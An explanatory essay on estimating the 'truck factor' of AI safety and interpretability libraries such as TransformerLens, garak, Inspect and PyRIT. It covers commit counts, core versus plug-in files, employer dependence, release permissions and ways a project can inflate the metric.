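SAE Lens' *Training and Analyzing Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs)* lists two maintainers for SAELens, Joseph Bloom and David Chanin. Two maintainers are better than one, but the list only shows who is responsible for the library, and one of them could still have written most of the code.

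SAELens also depends on TransformerLens, another library in the sample. SourcePulse's *SAELens by decoderesearch* describes the two as closely integrated, although SAELens can also work with nnsight and other libraries. Bloom maintained TransformerLens as well before passing it to Bryce Meyer. Truck factors for the two libraries would not be independent, because at one time Bloom's departure would have affected both.

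A fault from late 2024 shows the dependence in practice. An account that appears to be Chanin's reported that TransformerLens failed to load because its list of required libraries left one out. Meyer opened a pull request that added the missing library and another for a new release, 2.9.1. Ecosyste.ms' *GitHub / TransformerLensOrg/TransformerLens issues and pull requests* lists the report and both pull requests. The repair was simple, but users could not install it until somebody with the necessary permissions published the release.

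### How TransformerLens changed hands

Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, created TransformerLens in 2022. The repository dates from August of that year, according to ecosyste.ms' *TransformerLensOrg/TransformerLens* page. Bloom later became the maintainer, and at the end of March 2024 he asked Meyer, a software engineer with almost 15 years of experience, if he wanted to take over. Meyer reports in *TransformerLens 2.0* that he became the primary maintainer in April, working part time. By June 2026, TransformerLens's introductory page listed Meyer and Jonah Larson as maintainers.

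The library had contributors before Meyer arrived, but it seems to have lacked someone with time to review and merge their work. Many pull requests had waited a long time for a reply. In his first month, the project merged about 30 of them, from around 20 people, which added support for Llama 3 and Mixtral, among other changes. A truck factor could not have revealed this shortage because it only measures how many people know the code.

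Some knowledge had also been lost. Earlier releases had changed or removed commands that users' programs relied on, and Meyer found a handful of these changes while updating old demonstrations. He wrote that he did not know their full extent and that tracing them all would probably not be a good use of his time. Instead, he numbered the next release 2.0 to signal that older programs might stop working, and promised that later 2.x releases would stay compatible. This is a modest example of the damage that truck factors are meant to help people anticipate. The project could continue without its maintainer knowing about every earlier change, but some users had to find the incompatibilities themselves.

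A lifetime commit count would have been the same the day before and after the handover. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Nanda had made 600 of the first 1,000 commits. The 50% count would have been one in March 2024, counting only Nanda, even though Bloom was already maintaining the library. It would still have been one in April, when Meyer had just started.

The count would then have changed slowly. Nanda's 600 commits would make up at least half of the total until other people had added 201 more. Developers opened about 19 pull requests a month in the four months to February 2025. At that rate, with one commit for each pull request, the count would take almost a year to rise to two. Meyer, who opened 43% of the pull requests, would need about six years to overtake Nanda as the top committer.

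The pull requests from those four months give a much better picture of the library in early 2025. Meyer opened 33 of the 77, degenfabian opened 23, and 15 other people opened the remaining 21. Nanda opened none. But a count of recent work also lags behind changes in who the library depends on. In April 2024 the library was about to depend on Meyer, who had made few or none of the previous year's commits.

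The number of pull requests also depends on how people divide their work. Nine of degenfabian's 23 made the same small change, removing one mathematical command from different parts of the code. If those nine counted as one, Meyer's share would rise from 43% to 48%, close to half.

Contributors other than Meyer proposed support for Phi 4, Qwen2.5, Mistral-Nemo, Llama 3.1 and OLMo. This is encouraging, because users had told Meyer that missing models were one of their most common problems. But Meyer opened all eight pull requests that named a new version, so in early 2025 the library's releases seem to have depended on one person, even though several people could extend it.

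Counting file authors instead of commits would not have solved these problems, because version 2.0 reorganised the code. It split one file of almost 3,000 lines into 18 files, one for each component. Whoever made the split may get the credit for creating the new files, and could therefore count as an author of all 18 without having written the code in them. An estimate could then show that knowledge had passed to a new maintainer when much of it had not.

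The new release process could distort a commit count too. Since version 2.0, contributors have sent most changes to a development branch, which the maintainers copy to the main branch when they publish a release. A program that reads only the main branch misses those changes until the next release. If a maintainer combined each release's changes into one commit, the program would also credit that maintainer with everyone else's work.

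Documents that name the maintainers can also be out of date. The copy of the introductory page that ecosyste.ms stored in June 2024 still named Bloom, two months after Meyer started.

### Which libraries still depend on their founders?

TransformerLens no longer depends on Nanda's commits. Its primary maintainer has changed at least twice, and by 2026 two people shared the role.

Garak still depends heavily on its founder, Derczynski, who made 74% of its commits and still leads the project. If he stopped committing, other people would have to make more than 600 further commits before the lifetime 50% count rose to two. They had made only 340 in total when the commits were counted. Anyone relying on the lifetime count would therefore still think garak had one indispensable developer long after others had replaced him.

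Inspect has grown quickly without becoming less dependent on its leading developer. According to Ecosyste.ms, 1,403 of its 1,613 pull requests were opened in the past year. The two jjallaire accounts opened 85 of the 210 older pull requests (40%) and 570 of the recent ones (41%). Dragonstyle's share rose from 15% to 22%, giving the library a stronger second developer, while everyone else's combined share fell.

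PyRIT moved in the other direction, with rlundeen2's share of commits falling from at least 37% before the past year to at most 23% since. Nobody made more than 102 of the past year's 442 commits, so at least 62 of rlundeen2's 164 must be among the 166 older ones. PyRIT's lifetime figures understate this change because the library is young and almost three quarters of its commits are from the past year.

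The top committer to lm-evaluation-harness has made 687 commits over the library's lifetime. Nobody made more than 92 in the past year, so at least 595 of those commits are older. The lifetime ranking therefore mostly reflects earlier work, while Abbasi and Schoelkopf have been the most active recently. The library may have passed from one group of developers to another, but this does not prove it, because Abbasi or Schoelkopf could also be the lifetime leader.

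The DDS can reveal little about such changes. Between the earlier and later counts for the same library, the number of committers grew from 59 to 292, but the DDS rose only from 0.72 to 0.77. It would also have changed little if a new leading developer had replaced the old one and made a similar share of the commits.

There is not enough evidence to say whether SAELens and nnsight still rely on their founders. Both now belong to organisations, which makes it easier to pass on permissions, but garak's move to Nvidia shows that a library can change hosts and still rely on its founder.

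### Are these numbers low for open-source software?

Dependence on a few people is common in open-source software. Avelino and colleagues found that 65% of 133 popular GitHub projects had a truck factor of one or two, and more than half of the 1,932 projects in the later study of abandonment had a truck factor of one. Even pandas and TensorFlow had a truck factor of two. If the standard algorithm gave mostly ones and twos for the nine safety libraries, they would be typical of open-source projects.

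The 50% counts in this sample measure something different from the algorithm, so they do not show what it would return. They are unusually high for public repositories. In the World of Code collection, 96.5% of projects have a 50% count of one, which puts PyRIT and lm-evaluation-harness in the top few percent. This is easy to achieve, because the collection includes millions of personal projects with only one contributor.

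Curl is a fairer comparison for garak. It was already widely used in 2017, when Stenberg had made about 57% of its commits. Garak's 74% is higher, but its repository was two years old when ecosyste.ms stored its commit record, while curl was almost two decades old in 2017.

Age and size probably explain much of the concentration in the sample. Inspect and PyRIT were less than two years old when ecosyste.ms recorded them, so few newcomers had had time to learn the code. The median project in Avelino's sample had 197 developers, compared with 28 for garak and 75 for PyRIT. lm-evaluation-harness is the only safety library in the table with more than 197 committers, and it dates from August 2020, which makes it older than Inspect and PyRIT.

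Lesser-known safety libraries may well depend on fewer people. These nine are among the best known, and five have a company, a government institute or an established research organisation behind them. Three of the 28 robustness tools had a single contributor, and such tools would not appear in a sample of prominent libraries.

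## How should the count be adapted to these libraries, and how can a low one be raised?

A simple commit count may credit a founder who has left, or hide a single maintainer behind hundreds of people who each contributed one test. A more careful audit of an AI safety library has six steps:

1. Merge the aliases of each developer and remove bots.
2. Separate the core files from the plug-in files.
3. Restrict the count to people who have been active recently.
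4. Run at least two estimators and report the range of their results.
5. Name the people whose departure produces each result.
6. Ask the maintainers about the number and the names.

The order of the steps matters because, in the third step, a developer's old e-mail address would look like a colleague who has left if it hadn't already been merged with the current one. In a small library, an auditor can manually check the twenty most active names, where mistakes affect the count most.

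A year is a reasonable window for the third step. Engineers' estimates of how fast they forget code would justify a shorter one, but a small library may have too few commits in four months to compare contributors. The auditor can assign file authors from the full history, then treat those inactive during the window as gone and count only further departures. If that count is zero, the core has already lost the people it depended on.

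The two estimators should use different evidence. Avelino's algorithm and Cosentino's tool both read commits, so an auditor could pair one of them with a count of who reviews and discusses changes. If the commit-based estimate of the truck factor is one and the other is three, it is better to report "one to three" than the average.

It may be easier to tell whether a project depends on very few people than to find the exact number. Jabrayilzade and colleagues describe csDetector, a tool that gives only a yes or no answer. On its developers' own dataset, it was right in 97% of cases, compared with 84% for Avelino's algorithm.

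Naming the key people makes a truck factor easier to check, because maintainers can see whether anyone on the list has left. In the survey by Jabrayilzade and colleagues, 61% of engineers wanted to know not just the number but also the key people and the parts of the project at risk. But some engineers warned that a key engineer may start to feel irreplaceable, that people missing from the list may feel undervalued, and that others may leave a project that looks fragile. An outside auditor should therefore show the names to the maintainers before publishing them.

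The maintainers should give their own answers before they see the estimate, because people easily agree with a suggested number. Four of the twelve engineers whom Jabrayilzade and colleagues interviewed said that everyone on a small project usually knows its truck factor. For a library with five regular developers, asking the maintainers may be more useful than all the calculations.

### Which files belong to the core?

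In the Language Model Evaluation Harness, a task is a test that users can run, such as a set of science questions. As lm-evaluation-harness' *Your First Task* explains, contributors put each task in a subfolder of `lm_eval/tasks`. The main part of a task is a YAML file, a text file that specifies the dataset, question wording and scoring. Some tasks also have a Python file, `utils.py`, which prepares the data.

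The program can also load tasks from outside the repository, so its core does not need any particular task. An auditor can treat the task subfolders as plug-in files and the rest of the code as the core. Excluding the subfolders by name is safer than relying on file types, because an estimator that counts only files in programming languages may skip the YAML files but still include every `utils.py`.

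Garak, the red-teaming library, is harder to divide. The table is organized by the folders described in garak's *How garak runs*, but the last column is a judgement.

| Folder | What the code does | Core or plug-in? |
|---|---|---|
| `garak/probes` | Sends attacks and other test prompts | Plug-in, except `base.py` |
| `garak/detectors` | Checks replies for a particular failure | Plug-in, except `base.py` |
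| `garak/buffs` | Alters attacks to create variations | Plug-in |
| `garak/generators` | Connects garak to the model under test | Plug-in, except `base.py` |
| `garak/harnesses` | Organises the test run | Core |
| `garak/evaluators` | Reports the results | Core |

The attacks are in `garak/probes`. For example, one group of probes hides instructions in encoded text, and another adds a disruptive string of characters to the prompt. The other files in the folder build on shared code in `base.py`, so that file belongs to the core. According to NVIDIA's *garak, LLM vulnerability scanner*, developers can test a new detector with a blank probe and a blank model, so garak can run without any particular attack.

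Garak's developers also call harnesses and evaluators plug-ins, but a normal run needs one of each. Excluding all plug-ins from the count would leave very little core code. Generators, which connect garak to the models it tests, could reasonably be included or excluded. Garak can run without its OpenAI generator, but anyone testing OpenAI's models needs it. An auditor could calculate the truck factor with and without generators.

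Inspect's developers already keep the framework separate from its plug-ins. The UK AI Security Institute publishes the framework as a package, and another repository, Inspect Evals, holds evaluations that run on it. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository* (2025) describes more than 70 community-contributed evaluations in Inspect Evals eight months after the repository was published. A truck factor for Inspect therefore mostly reflects the framework, and one for Inspect Evals would mostly reflect plug-ins.

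Inspect Evals has since moved new plug-ins out of its repository as well. According to its *Technical Contribution Guide*, it no longer accepts code for new evaluations. Contributors keep the code elsewhere and add an entry to a register. *About the Register* describes the quality checks for these entries as "fairly minimal". This change makes the repository's truck factor easier to interpret, but the truck factor would not change if the only author of a registered evaluation left.

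Plug-ins can greatly raise the truck factor without making the core authors easier to replace. In an invented example, an evaluation library has ten core files, seven written only by Ana and three only by Ben, so its truck factor is one. Sixty volunteers then each add one task file. The library now has 70 files, so 36 must lose their authors for more than half to be abandoned. Avelino's algorithm removes Ana, Ben and 26 volunteers, which gives a truck factor of 28, even though Ana is as hard to replace as before.

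The robustness measure from Piccolo and colleagues, which depends on how people connect different files, hardly reacts to the volunteers:

| Files counted | Avelino's algorithm | Robustness, in people |
|---|---|---|
| Ten core files | 1 | 0.6 |
| Core files and 60 tasks | 28 | 0.9 |

A large gap between these two estimators is therefore a sign that plug-in files may have inflated the count.

The excluded files still matter to some users. A laboratory that publishes scores from a single task depends on whoever maintains that task, even if ten people maintain the library's core, so it should check that task's authors separately.

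### How many employers does the library depend on?

If several developers share an employer, that employer can end all their work on the library with one decision. A count by employer repeats the calculation with everyone employed by the same organisation treated as one person. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a library has ten core files, each with only one author, and that four people wrote three, three, two and two of them. The truck factor is two. If the same institute employs both people who wrote three files, the count by employer is one.

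Counting by person and counting by employer can give very different truck factors in company projects. Avelino and colleagues found that projects with an unusually high share of authors among their developers often had company support. In V8, Google's JavaScript engine, 75% of developers were authors of at least one file, and in IntelliJ, JetBrains' programming tool, 73% were, compared with a median of 23%. V8 had a truck factor of eleven and IntelliJ had nine, but counted by employer, both would probably have had a truck factor of one.

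PocketHub became almost inactive after GitHub stopped maintaining it. In *Fixing The Open Source Bus Number*, Grinovero and Cummins (2026) warn that even a project with many active contributors can halt if they all work for one company and its priorities change. They are practitioners who work on Quarkus, a framework for Java programs, and they did not test this claim.

An employer can also protect a project by replacing someone who leaves, as the IPython developer expected. In the 2015 survey, five answers mentioned funding or paid developers as protection against losing key people. But hiring can be slow. One engineer told Jabrayilzade and colleagues about a three-year search for a suitable person. The type of employer may matter too, since scientific projects with a core author in the US government tended to stay active longer.

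It isn't always clear who the employer is. Inspect Evals started in 2024 as a joint project of Arcadia Impact, the UK AI Security Institute and the Vector Institute, a Canadian research centre. Jay, the repository's head of technology and standards, wrote in an online comment that Arcadia Impact ran the repository under a contract with the UK institute and that the developers were contractors. One could therefore count several independent workers, the one organisation that managed them, or the one government body that paid for the work. Arcadia Impact also sought funding for the project on Manifund, a site for charitable grants (*Inspect Evals*).

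By November 2026, the London nonprofit Generality Labs maintained the Inspect Evals repository, according to its *inspect-evals 0.30.0* (2026), so the project had continued after a change of host. It also accepted code changes only from contributors the maintainers had approved in advance, which may make it harder for new people to learn the code. An auditor should ask who funds the work and when that funding ends, as well as who is named in the contract.

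The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) offers a stricter definition. To earn a gold badge under its *FLOSS Best Practices Criteria (Gold Badge)*, a project needs at least two "unassociated" significant contributors. Contributors are associated if the same organisation pays them and stands to benefit from the project, according to OpenSSF's *BadgeApp*. A significant contributor has done non-trivial work in the past year, such as 50 commits, 1,000 lines of code or 20 pages of documentation.

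Under this definition, researchers at two universities count as unassociated even if the same government programme funds both. That makes sense if the concern is company control, but one budget cut could end both grants.

An automated check, OpenSSF Scorecard, reads the company that developers list on their GitHub profiles. For the top score, the latest 30 commits must include at least five from each of three people at different companies. Profiles can be blank or out of date, and 30 commits may cover little time. Inspect's developers opened about 1,400 pull requests in a year, so at one commit per pull request, 30 commits would cover about a week.

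### Who can merge changes and publish releases?

An audit should measure who knows the code, and separately count how many people can merge changes and how many can publish a release. If either count is one, the library has a weak point, whatever its truck factor.

An outside auditor can check much of this. GitHub shows who merged each pull request and who published each release, and the Python Package Index lists the accounts that maintain a package. Counting the people who did each job over the past year gives a rough minimum. It misses anyone who has permission but hasn't used it, and it may include someone who has since lost access. If an automated account publishes the releases, the auditor needs to find out who can start or repair the automation. Only administrators can see some of the settings that control merging, so the maintainers have to confirm the result.

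OpenSSF requires projects to share permissions before it requires them to share knowledge of the code. Its *FLOSS Best Practices Criteria (Silver Badge)* requires a project to be able to accept changes and release new versions within a week of confirming that it has lost any one person. A truck factor of two is only recommended for silver but is required for gold.

Having only one person with access is also the easiest weakness to fix. A second maintainer may need months to learn the code, but the first can grant access in minutes. OpenSSF suggests that someone who runs a project alone could leave the keys in a lockbox and pass on any legal rights, such as those to a domain name, in a will. Giving access to a few well-chosen people is better than giving it to many, because of the risk of another backdoor like the one in XZ Utils.

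### What do developers recommend?

In the 2015 survey, Avelino and colleagues also asked which practices could reduce the harm from losing a project's main developers. The table shows how many answers mentioned each practice and how the practice would likely affect the truck factor their algorithm calculates.

| Practice | Answers | Effect on the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Documentation | 36 | None, because the algorithm leaves documentation out |
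| Active community | 15 | Raises it only if more people become file authors |
| Automatic tests | 10 | Depends on who writes the test files |
| Readable code | 10 | No direct effect |
| Comments in the code | 7 | No direct effect |
| Funding or paid developers | 5 | Raises it only if more people become file authors |
| Shared repository permissions | 4 | None |

Only two answers mentioned practices for sharing knowledge. Most of the developers' suggestions would make a departure less harmful without changing the estimate. For example, a library with an excellent guide for its next maintainer could still have a truck factor of one.

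These answers are opinions, and the survey did not compare projects that followed a practice with projects that did not. The closest thing to a test is Homebrew-Cask, which had already lost its main author. A developer there credited the smooth transition to thorough documentation and to people willing to teach newcomers the project's rules. This is a single case, and the developer was explaining the success after the fact.

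The engineers Jabrayilzade and colleagues consulted put more emphasis on spreading knowledge. They suggested rotating people between parts of a project, reviewing each other's code, having key developers give talks, and involving the team in decisions about the parts at risk. Some preferred to keep the key people through high salaries and good relationships, which may delay a departure but leaves the project just as dependent on them.

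Open-source projects can't always copy these methods. Grinovero and Cummins describe pair programming, two people working on the same code together, as the classic remedy, but they find it harder when contributors work in different places and at different times. Pair programming also doesn't protect a project if its contributors' employer changes its plans. Quarkus joined a foundation so that no single company could own it, though Grinovero and Cummins describe the logistics as difficult. They also recommend keeping code under a GitHub organisation instead of a personal account, so that somebody else has access if a maintainer disappears.

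AI-generated code needs a further rule because a developer can submit it without learning how it works. Inspect Evals encourages contributors to use coding agents but requires a person to review and test the agents' code before submission. If contributors follow the rule, a name in the commit history is better evidence that someone has at least read the code.

### Can reassigning people raise the truck factor?

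A project may be able to reduce its dependence on key people by reassigning tasks, without hiring anyone. *Evaluating and Improving Projects' Bus-Factor* (Piccolo, De Meo and Terracina, 2025) uses a graph of people and tasks to look for reassignments that raise a project's robustness score.

Here is a small invented example. Ana and Ben both work on parts 1 and 2 of a library, while Cy and Dee both work on parts 3 and 4. The two pairs share no work. Ben then gives part 1 to Dee and takes part 3 in return:

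| Person | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 and 2 | 1 and 2 |
| Ben | 1 and 2 | 2 and 3 |
| Cy | 3 and 4 | 3 and 4 |
| Dee | 3 and 4 | 4 and 1 |

Everyone still has two parts, and every part still has two people. But shared work now connects all four parts, and they stay connected if any one person leaves. Robustness rises from 2 people to about 2.7. Avelino's algorithm gives a truck factor of four before and after the swap, because it depends only on whether anyone remains on each part.

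Piccolo and colleagues report in their 2026 paper that the earlier method raised the score of a project to build a biomass power plant by 40%. They also generated 1,700 artificial projects and tried swaps like Ben and Dee's on them. Both robustness and the minimum critical set, on which Avelino's truck factor is based, tended to be higher when people with many tasks worked on the tasks that many others shared. The same arrangement can leave an obscure task to one person who works on nothing else, and a better overall score may not reveal this.

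The 40% is a change in the group's own measure, and it does not show that anyone learned a new task or that the project would have coped better with a departure. The measure also ignores people's skills and the importance of each task, as Piccolo and colleagues acknowledge. In software, someone given a new file has to spend time working on it before they can maintain it.

The method also assumes that a manager can decide who does what. Nvidia or the UK AI Security Institute can ask an employee to learn another part of a library, but a volunteer can refuse. When a project recruits, Piccolo and colleagues recommend choosing people who will connect distant parts of it. For garak, that might mean someone who writes attacks and also repairs the code that runs them.

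### How can a project meet a target on paper?

Requiring a minimum truck factor gives developers a reason to raise the estimate in the easiest way. In the invented library with ten core files, suppose Ana created her seven files and changed each of them twice more. Ben then corrects comments in two of those files, with three commits to each. The degree-of-authorship formula now counts him as a joint author of both. If Ana leaves, exactly half of the core files still have an author, so the algorithm has to remove Ben as well. Ben has learned almost nothing from his six trivial commits, but they have raised the estimated truck factor from one to two, the minimum for a gold badge.

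Including plug-in files or leaving aliases unmerged can raise the count just as much with no new work. An auditor who publishes the list of excluded files and merged names makes these shortcuts easier to notice.

A project can also meet a target with outdated information. Projects certify themselves for OpenSSF's badges. The gold entry for the badge project itself, last updated in May 2026, still lists Dan Kohn among three people who "could easily continue its maintenance". Linux Foundation Public Health's *Passing of Dan Kohn* (2020) announced his death in November 2020. The entry gives the same employer for the other two, so the three names no longer show that the project has two unassociated contributors. The project may still meet both requirements if it has other contributors or if one of the two has changed jobs, but a reader can't tell from the entry.

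Temporary absences offer a more direct test. Nine of the twelve engineers whom Jabrayilzade and colleagues interviewed had worked on projects where a crucial part depended on so few people that illness or a holiday could stall it. An outsider can find the most recent two- or three-week period in which a library's leading developer made no commits, and check whether anyone else repaired the core, merged changes and published a release. A lack of activity may only mean that nothing urgent came up. If someone else diagnosed a serious fault and released the fix, that is much better evidence of shared knowledge than a few small edits to the leading developer's files.
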